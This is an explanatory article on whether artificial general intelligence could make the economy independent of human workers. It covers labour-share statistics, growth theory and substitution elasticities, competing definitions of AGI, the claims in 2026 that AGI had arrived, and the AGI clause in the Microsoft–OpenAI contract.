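# Artificial general intelligence, the technological singularity, and whether an economy can outgrow human participation

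## What roles do people play in an economy?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work. The technological singularity is a period in which technical progress or output speeds up so much that past trends are no longer a guide. Both ideas raise the question of whether an economy could keep growing without human workers, and perhaps without human buyers, owners or managers, if machines could do the work that people do. Answering it requires a little growth theory and a clear view of what people do in an economy now.

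### Three claims that can come apart

Discussions of AI and the economy tend to mix three claims, any of which can be true while the other two are false. The first is that machines can do a task, or all tasks. The second is that output will rise much faster than it does today. The third is that people will lose their place in the economy, first as workers and perhaps later in other ways.

Present-day AI is capable, but it has had little visible effect on jobs or growth so far. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes its effects on the labour market to date as fairly muted, although measured use of AI has grown rapidly. US growth has not jumped either. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) put it at an annual rate of 1.5% for the second quarter of 2026. Korinek and colleagues point out that the data are consistent both with effects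 that stay small and with a change that has only just begun.

This kind of lag could last. The economists Jones and Tonetti built a model in which growth accelerates very slowly even when machines do most tasks, because output still depends on "weak links", the tasks still done by people, who improve slowly. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write and ten hours to check. A machine that writes it instantly cuts the total from twenty hours to ten, but the total can't fall further until checking gets faster.

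The Industrial Revolution is the obvious example of a speed-up without the other two. It raised the world's growth rate from near zero to above 2% a year, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of what growth theory implies about AI. No machine of that era came close to general cognitive ability, and workers still received most of the income.

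The United States is a partial example of people's share of income falling without growth speeding up. The labour share is the part of income that goes to people for their work, as opposed to the owners of capital and land. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947. AI is not the main cause of the fall in the labour share, because most of the fall came before the current generation of AI. The share was 66.2% at the end of 1960, as Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* for the news site Axios, and it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010.

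### Four roles

The phrase "people's place in the economy" is vague because people play several roles at once. They work, and they buy what the economy produces. They also own property and save. Ownership determines who receives the income from machines and land, while saving determines how much of this year's output goes into new machines. Finally, people make and enforce the rules by writing laws, judging cases, collecting taxes, and deciding who may own what.

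One person need not be a worker, buyer, owner and voter all at once. A pensioner buys, owns and votes but does no paid work. A foreign shareholder owns part of a country's factories but has no vote there. Losing one role therefore does not automatically mean losing the others, but the roles are linked. Most people pay for what they buy out of wages, and someone who has never earned much has usually not saved much.

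Economists have studied the first role, work, far more closely than the others, and a result about work can easily be mistaken for a result about every role. Korinek and colleagues leave out political economy and the feedback in which displaced workers spend less, causing other workers to lose their jobs. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that output is always at its potential, which rules out a slump in demand, "arguably the outcome the displacement literature fears most". In the same model, a foreign owner of AI ends up buying the country's whole capital stock. This result follows mechanically from assuming a closed economy, in which the owner can invest its income only in domestic assets. When the model includes foreign trade, it produces a range instead of a single figure.

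*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes one scenario in which scarce human thinking holds output back and AI has a limited effect on inequality. In another, human thinking is no longer essential, growth accelerates, and the AI itself captures a rising share of the economy, so people do not enjoy the gains. Today the income from a machine goes to its owner, so AI systems could keep theirs only if people changed the rules about ownership or lost the power to enforce them.

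The later questions take these roles in turn, beginning with work.

### Output, wages and the labour share

Economists write output as Y, capital (machines, buildings, computers) as K and labour (hours of work) as L. If a bakery with a fixed number of ovens bakes 94 loaves a day with nine hours of work and 100 with ten, the tenth hour adds six loaves. In a competitive market the wage settles at about that level, since a bakery that paid less would lose its bakers to a rival that could pay a little more and still profit. The bakers earn this wage for all ten hours, so they receive 60 loaves and the owner of the ovens gets 40, which makes the labour share 60%.

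Measured labour shares depend on which businesses and income are counted, so comparisons over time are reliable only within one series. The BLS figure of 52.8% covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their labour. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of all US domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Korinek and colleagues start their model from 60%.

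Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. If output doubles from 100 loaves to 200 while the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, workers' pay rises from 60 loaves to 80. In the United States, however, BLS found that output per hour rose by 2.2% over the year to mid-2026 while hourly pay, after inflation, fell by 0.1%.

### Growth rates and two regularities

An economy's doubling time is about 0.69 divided by its growth rate. Output doubles in about 35 years at 2% a year, and in 23 years at 3%, which is roughly the world's rate today. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", it doubles in 2.3 years if growth compounds continuously, or 2.6 if it compounds yearly. If the growth rate itself rises as the economy grows, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Economists call this hyperbolic growth.

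In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones shows that US output per person has grown at a steady 2% a year for nearly 150 years. At that pace, income doubles about every 35 years and grows sixteenfold in about 140. This steady growth is the first of two regularities that economists associate with Nicholas Kaldor, who drew up a list of such facts around 1960. The second is that labour's share of income stays roughly constant. Kaldor pointed out, in a passage that Smith (2019) quotes, that if the share of wages is steady, real wages rise in proportion to productivity. This is why people expect a richer economy to make its workers richer too.

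Neither regularity always holds. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (2019) retested Kaldor's list on the postwar United States and United Kingdom and found that it broadly holds, but growth in output per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and the US labour share has fallen since 1990. Steady growth is also unusual over a longer span. Charles Jones and Paul Romer, in a list of updated facts reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, describe growth that accelerated over thousands of years from virtually nothing.

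### Why substitution decides so much

A production function is a formula that gives output for any amounts of capital and labour. A common one is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital, and *r* sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually measure that ease by the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r) in this formula. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour, an elasticity of 2 means firms will use about 2% more machines per hour of labour, and an elasticity of 0.5 means about 0.5% more. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the range with consumer goods. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since a spare left shoe is useless. Factory goods and handmade goods replace each other easily, so people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods when these became plentiful. Food is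 hard to replace, so it took a larger share of people's income when it was scarce.

With *a* at 0.4 and one unit each of capital and labour, output is 1 and the labour share is 60%, whatever the elasticity. Capital then rises to 100 units while labour stays fixed.

With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, and output is 1/(0.4/100 + 0.6), or 1.66. With an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5, and output is (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)², or 21.2. The table adds two boundary cases. At an elasticity of exactly one, the formula becomes K^0.4 × L^0.6 (the "Cobb–Douglas" form). Under perfect substitution, a machine can stand in for a worker.

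| Elasticity of substitution | r | Output after capital grows 100-fold | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.66 | 99% |
| 1 | 0 | 6.3 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 21.2 | 13% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 40.6 | 1.5% |

In the first row, a hundredfold increase in machines less than doubles output. Labour is the scarce input that limits output, and it receives nearly all income. A second hundredfold increase raises output by less than 1%, because output can never exceed 1.67. In the third row, the second increase raises output from 21 to about 1,650. Machines account for nearly all the growth there, and labour's share of income shrinks, although the hourly wage rises to 4.6 times its starting level after the first increase and about 41 times after the second.

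The later edition of the survey, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), puts today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than one. This fits Kaldor's two regularities. When labour is the bottleneck, inventors gain most by making each hour of work more productive, and in the developed world they have done so at about 2% a year. Effective labour and capital then grow at the same rate, output grows with them, and the shares of income going to labour and capital stay constant.

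Both the estimate and the formula are open to dispute. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* sets out the objections: economists disagree about whether the elasticity exceeds one, the elasticity may not be stable, and adding ovens, lorries and servers into a single K is not always coherent. Much of the measured rise in capital's share may also come from housing and firms' mark-ups over cost, which have little to do with machines. Kaldor himself doubted that theories of this kind could plausibly explain the facts on the list.

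The first row is also an unreliable guide to the future because the table adds more machines of the same kind, whereas AI may change what machines can do. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between different tasks at 0.5, as in the first row, but labour's share still falls in all three of their scenarios because AI takes over tasks that people used to do. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year and labour's share drops from 60% to 45%. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

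If machines could do every task, capital and labour would be perfect substitutes, and the economy would move to the bottom row. Trammell and Korinek conclude that under almost any standard assumptions both regularities would then end: growth would accelerate sharply, because machines could build more machines without more workers, and the labour share would fall towards zero. They describe one exception, in which machines alone can build machines but consumer goods still need people, with a Cobb–Douglas production function. Growth can then be very fast while the labour share stays constant. They set this case aside because it depends on the elasticity in consumer goods being exactly one.

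### Full automation is not an economy without workers

Full automation means that machines can do every task that production needs, at a cost that makes them worth using. An economy without workers is one in which nobody actually works in production or management. The second condition is stronger. In the bottom row of the table, people still work, but their output is a small part of a much larger total, 0.6 units out of 40.6.

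Horses and sailboats are a useful comparison for human workers. Motor vehicles and motorboats took over most of what horses and sailboats did, yet Trammell and Korinek note that total real spending on horses and sailboats has since risen and fallen without approaching zero. They also report Korinek's conjecture that, after full automation, people might stay in demand in childcare and other services whose buyers want a human connection, in sport and the arts, in religious services, and in overseeing AI. Economic theory cannot predict what such work would pay.

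Even if machines could do every job, many people could still be employed, because a patient may insist on a human nurse and a law may require a human judge. Work would disappear altogether only if buyers stopped wanting people in such jobs and lawmakers stopped requiring them, or if people chose not to work because they had enough to live on from other sources.

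## What counts as artificial general intelligence?

Researchers and companies define "AGI" so differently that a system can meet one definition and fall well short of another. Most definitions also describe intelligence rather than work, so a forecast that AGI will arrive by some date may imply very little about jobs.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human thinking. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's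 paper. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a 2007 book, which described an AGI as having some understanding and control of itself and being able to learn to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was built.

The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among computer scientists who thought their field had become too narrow. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a put-down that split the field into people doing meaningful work and others wasting their time on games.

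Early ideas of a generally intelligent machine included manual work. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell says that physical tasks dropped out of the common definitions once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Most of the definitions below also leave out physical tasks, although a lot of paid work still consists of making, moving and maintaining things or caring for people.

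### A formula for intelligence

An IQ score ranks a person against other people, which is not much use for a machine that may be thousands of times better or worse than any of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute measure that would work for a person, a dog or a chess program. They started from the idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

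Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is anything that takes in information and acts on it. An environment, μ, is a situation that sends the agent observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, which never exceeds 1. E is the set of all environments with this cap on rewards that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. K does not stand for capital here. Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

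The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment, and it halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Some weighting like this is unavoidable because E contains infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justified theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

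The formula sensibly gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue earns a very high reward in chess, but its total is very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

Nobody can calculate the score, however. Finding K for an environment means finding the shortest program that describes it and ruling out every shorter one. Some of those programs never stop running, and no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore develops a practical approximation. The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter point out that switching computers changes K by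 at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But because the weights are powers of two, a ten-bit change in K would change an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The environments that matter most to people, such as a hospital or a construction site, are not especially simple. The formula also doesn't specify how high a score makes a system an AGI, so somebody would have to decide that even if Υ were calculated perfectly.

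### Testing machines as psychologists test people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test for this, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, made each worth 10% of the total score, and counted 100% as AGI. They then scored two of OpenAI's models.

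| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

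Each ability has its own marking scheme. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth 10 points: 2 for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 earned full marks on everything except induction, where it got 2 of 4, and adapting to unstated rules, where it got 0. The scheme describes tasks rather than specific questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time, but two graders may give the same model different marks.

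The test shows well where a model is weak. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, because their makers freeze them after training and they start each session afresh. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) consider this memory gap the only one that needs a breakthrough and expect ordinary engineering to close the others.

In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The closest thing to an update is a forecast by Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, who gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he said that newer models had strengthened this view.

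Equal weights are the easiest part to criticize, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, leaving it with a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the problem is the averaging itself, because it lets strengths make up for a missing ability. Other kinds of average penalize low scores more. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. Fourati averages the results across a range of these methods, from the ordinary mean to the harmonic. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with an ordinary average that Fourati puts at 58%, and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27%.

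Fourati is probably right that a plain average overrates systems with uneven scores, but GPT-5's score of 24% is unreliable. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A different tiny number would have given GPT-5 a different score.

It is also unclear whether human categories suit machines. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll groups are based on which abilities tend to vary together in people. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight language models written versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with data from people. Grouping the tasks by the human ability they involve did not reliably help predict how the models would behave, and random groups of the same size did about as well. The study did not test the ten abilities in the table, and it covered only text and models whose weights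 anyone can download. Still, if the result holds more widely, a model's score on one test of "working memory" may be a poor guide to how it does on others.

*A bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Hendrycks and colleagues switched off external tools for the test of long-term memory but let GPT-5 reason step by step in writing, which is arguably also a way of using one strength to cover for a weakness. The post concludes that the test assumes a self-contained mind like a person's and would fail an AGI made of several cooperating parts. Hendrycks and colleagues have a practical reason for distrusting such workarounds. Feeding a model a huge document is expensive and does not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

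Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, deals with several of these problems. It has ten faculties of its own:

- eight basic ones: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- two that combine them: problem solving and social cognition

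An evaluator would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms on each faculty. The AI would keep its built-in tools. There is no overall score, so a high score for reasoning can't offset a low one for learning. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each one.

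So far this is a plan, which Burnell and colleagues illustrate with imaginary systems. They say good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Reporting a profile at least avoids an argument about whether general intelligence exists. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that it doesn't exist in people or machines, because abilities can work against each other. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners.

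### Levels instead of a finish line

An earlier framework from Google DeepMind, Levels of AGI, replaces the single threshold with a scale. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate systems on performance and generality. An "emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The comparison is always with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is measured only against people literate and fluent in English.

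To be rated at a given level as a general system, an AI must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT to be competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, which made it an "emerging AGI". They require a system to be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask for help, but not to have physical skills. They treat the autonomy people give a system separately, and they count a system that could do the tasks as an AGI even if it is never deployed.

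Morris and colleagues place rival definitions of AGI at different levels of their scale. Legg's, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, falls under "competent AGI", while OpenAI's, which concerns economically valuable work, falls under "virtuoso AGI". People who disagree about whether something is AGI may be thinking of different levels.

Morris and colleagues grade generality much more crudely than performance, with five levels of performance above "no AI" but only two categories of generality, narrow and general. They list the spelling checker Grammarly as an expert narrow AI. A system with expert skill in 40% of all cognitive work and none in the rest would seem to belong in the same category. Scientific American notes that the framework does not specify how many tasks, or which ones, a system must be able to do to count as general. *Characterizing AI Agents for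 Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in levels as well, which seems a clear improvement, particularly for economic questions, since the difference between 5% and 40% of all cognitive work is enormous.

### Learning speed

In 2019, François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much it practiced, and how much the test differs from the practice. He argued against measuring skill itself, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Suppose two programs play a new game equally well, one after 50 rounds and the other after 50 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

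Chollet's ARC-AGI tests therefore consist of unfamiliar problems that most people find easy. In the current version, ARC-AGI-3, a system has to find its way through novel environments over many steps (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*).

This approach removes the list of tasks, a weak point of every definition based on performance. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that no system with finite resources could directly match people at everything, but that defining intelligence as adaptation provides an obvious measure, the speed of adapting to new tasks. The first point is less damaging to Morris and colleagues, whose definition covers most tasks rather than all. The paper also criticizes Chollet for using human cognition as the model of general intelligence while describing it as general only "in a limited sense."

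Efficiency is also hard to define precisely. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that the same learner can be quick at one stage and slow at another, so the result depends on when it is measured, and that the definition relies on strong assumptions about prior knowledge and computing power. It also warns that researchers who pursue learning efficiency may neglect abilities that people need. For example, a system could learn any puzzle in minutes and still not know how to do anyone's job.

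### Definitions about work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the charter leaves open what "most" means and which tasks count. One could measure "most" by tasks, hours or wages. If AI outperformed people in work that takes up 40% of all hours but earns 55% of all wages, it would be an AGI by wages but not by hours.

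The word "humans" is vague as well. Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that such wording could refer to the best person at a task, a random person or an average one.

Surveys of experts often use the term "high-level machine intelligence", but set very different thresholds for it. One definition requires a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Another, which Aguilera Briones (2026) quotes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second definition is similar to what Hendrycks and colleagues call "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. They distinguish this from AGI.

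The reference to cost matters because ability alone does not determine whether an AI replaces a worker. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 to review a contract, and an AI can do it equally well using $500 of computing. No client has a reason to switch. If the cost of computing falls to $5, the AI is no more intelligent than before, but the lawyer loses the work. The definition in OpenAI's charter does not include cost, so a system could meet it and still be too expensive to employ.

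Only definitions of this kind bear directly on jobs and growth. An employer choosing between a person and a machine compares what each can do and at what price, and a country's output rises when machines do more of the work. Nobody has a formula that uses universal intelligence, learning efficiency or a working-memory score to predict how that comparison will turn out or how much output will rise. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues recommend separate tests on real tasks for predicting economic effects.

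Even an economic definition of AGI is a weaker guide to growth than it may seem. It requires a system to do most work, not all of it, and the tasks still left to people can limit output, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links.

Some economic tests measure money instead of work. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a threshold for AGI of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes if an employer hires it for a job without realising it is an AI. This test comes much closer to measuring who does the work, although it covers one job at a time.

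Morris and colleagues make two general criticisms of economic definitions. Such definitions may miss abilities with no clear price, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They can also make AGI depend on deployment, so that a system would stop counting as AGI if a law banned its use. This second criticism is fair when the aim is to measure intelligence, but a machine that the law keeps out of use affects the economy differently from one that millions of firms employ.

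### One system, many verdicts

A hypothetical system could do all the office work people can do remotely, as well as a very good professional and for less than a professional's salary. It cannot handle physical objects or learn from experience. It can use a document it is given, but it doesn't improve with practice and remembers nothing between assignments. Such a system may be impossible, because many office jobs depend on learning over months. The example depends on the assumption that good files and notes can make up for the lack of such learning.

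| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Not AGI | It can't acquire lasting knowledge |
| Legg and Hutter | A low score, with no pass mark | Many environments reward learning over time |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI: 90% at best | It scores zero for memory storage |
| Burnell and colleagues | A profile with a deep hole | It falls far below the median person in learning |
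| Morris and colleagues | Narrow AI on a strict reading | General systems must be able to learn new skills |
| Chollet | Very low intelligence | It acquires almost no new skill |
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | It depends on how one counts "most" work |
| Every task, more cheaply | Not reached | It can't do physical work |
| Replacement AI | Not reached | It can't do physical work |
| $100 billion in profit | Quite possibly passed | It depends on sales |
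| Economic Turing Test | Passed for remote jobs | Employers would hire it |

None of the definitions centred on intelligence clearly counts this system as an AGI. A strict reading of Morris and colleagues would class it as narrow AI, the same category as Grammarly. A looser reading, which looks only at how many cognitive tasks the system can do, would probably class it as "expert AGI". Its inability to handle physical objects barely affects these classifications, but it rules the system out under definitions that cover every kind of work.

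Aguilera Briones found a similar spread when applying different definitions to an actual claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform educated adults at many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance could support the claim, but those based on psychology or learning did not. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the comparison illustrates the disagreement more than it measures it.

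Employers could still use the imagined system to replace accountants, programmers and call-centre staff, even though most researchers would not call it AGI. A system that scored 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test but cost $1,000 an hour to run would replace few workers.

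## Has artificial general intelligence been reached?

Several prominent people in the AI industry said in 2026 that AGI had arrived. Some of them used a much weaker definition than researchers do, and others gave none. Nobody has yet shown that a public model meets the more demanding definitions, although models improved so fast that some arguments made in the spring that AGI had not arrived were out of date by September.

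### Who said so, and by what definition

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the first of these claims in March. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman defined AGI as an AI that can start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, a definition he admitted might be "ridiculous". He asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI."

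Huang then greatly narrowed the claim by pointing out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last. He said an AI agent might write a simple app, sell it to a few billion people for 50 cents each, and go out of business soon afterwards, but he named no AI that had done this. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Fortune (2026) later attributed the definition of AGI to Huang, but it was Fridman's.

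On 26 August an analyst asked Huang how AGI would affect demand for Nvidia's chips. According to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he replied, "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI," and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". Limiting the claim to "many tasks" weakens it considerably, because AGI is supposed to be general.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a week later, on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single big moment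 he once expected. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Brockman most emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. That matters for office work, but it is only one ability, and in these reported remarks he does not compare Astra with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's own charter.

Three days after the launch, Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X. Fortune noted that he did not mention the billion-dollar company this time. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Without a definition, nobody can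 check the claim, though Huang's interest in selling chips doesn't make it false.

In August 2025, the research firm Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across different domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies this definition to Astra. Astra most clearly meets the tool-building criterion, because it wrote its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar games. It also learned during a session, but forgot everything afterwards. It was weakest at collaboration, because current models can ask what a user wants but don't adapt to a colleague over months.

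Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria in advance, but they are lenient. The general definition requires a system to act autonomously across domains, while the first of Forrester's four stages, "competent AGI", requires it only to work within one domain under close supervision. Most people would call such software a good tool rather than AGI.

### The case against

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argued before Astra's release that AGI had not arrived. His *Do we already have AGI?* checks four prominent definitions and finds that the models of the time met none of them. Todd reads OpenAI's definition as requiring that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, which he says was "clearly not reached". OpenAI's charter is less strict, referring to "most" valuable work, but employers were not close to preferring AI for most jobs either.

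Todd's second argument is that models' abilities were too uneven. Models could already recall more than any person and complete coding tasks that take an expert several hours. But they were still worse than almost everyone at running a project for more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and learning from long experience. One such gap can be enough to keep a person in the job.

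Some items on Todd's list are now out of date. Todd wrote that models were weaker than experts at original research, but Astra has since helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios. Models have also become better at using computers. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work on a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

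Other gaps remain. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Astra's rate of made-up answers on a knowledge test at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. Despite this big improvement, the result still fits Todd's complaint that models are bad at estimating how reliable their own answers are. Astra also did worse than its predecessor on a set of tasks weighted by economic value, and only matched it on the firm's overall index.

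### AGI as a legal trigger

From 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The 36-page contract, which became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter (techyes, 2026, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*). OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover the AGI system.

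This arrangement let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights by applying a definition that nobody knew how to measure. In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors could claim. At the time, this maximum was $92 billion for Microsoft alone and about $100 billion for the earliest investors together. The AI did not need to have earned the money, and Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation. The test therefore included an exact figure but still depended on a forecast that the two companies could dispute.

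By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were disputing the whole clause. Altman was suggesting that AGI was within sight, while Microsoft wanted the clause removed and was withholding its approval for OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the talk of AGI as hype and suggested that the real test would be world output growing by 10% a year. That test measures economic growth rather than ability, so an AI could match people at most work for years without passing it.

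The two companies signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) lists what still depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to offer access to OpenAI's models through an API, would last until AGI.
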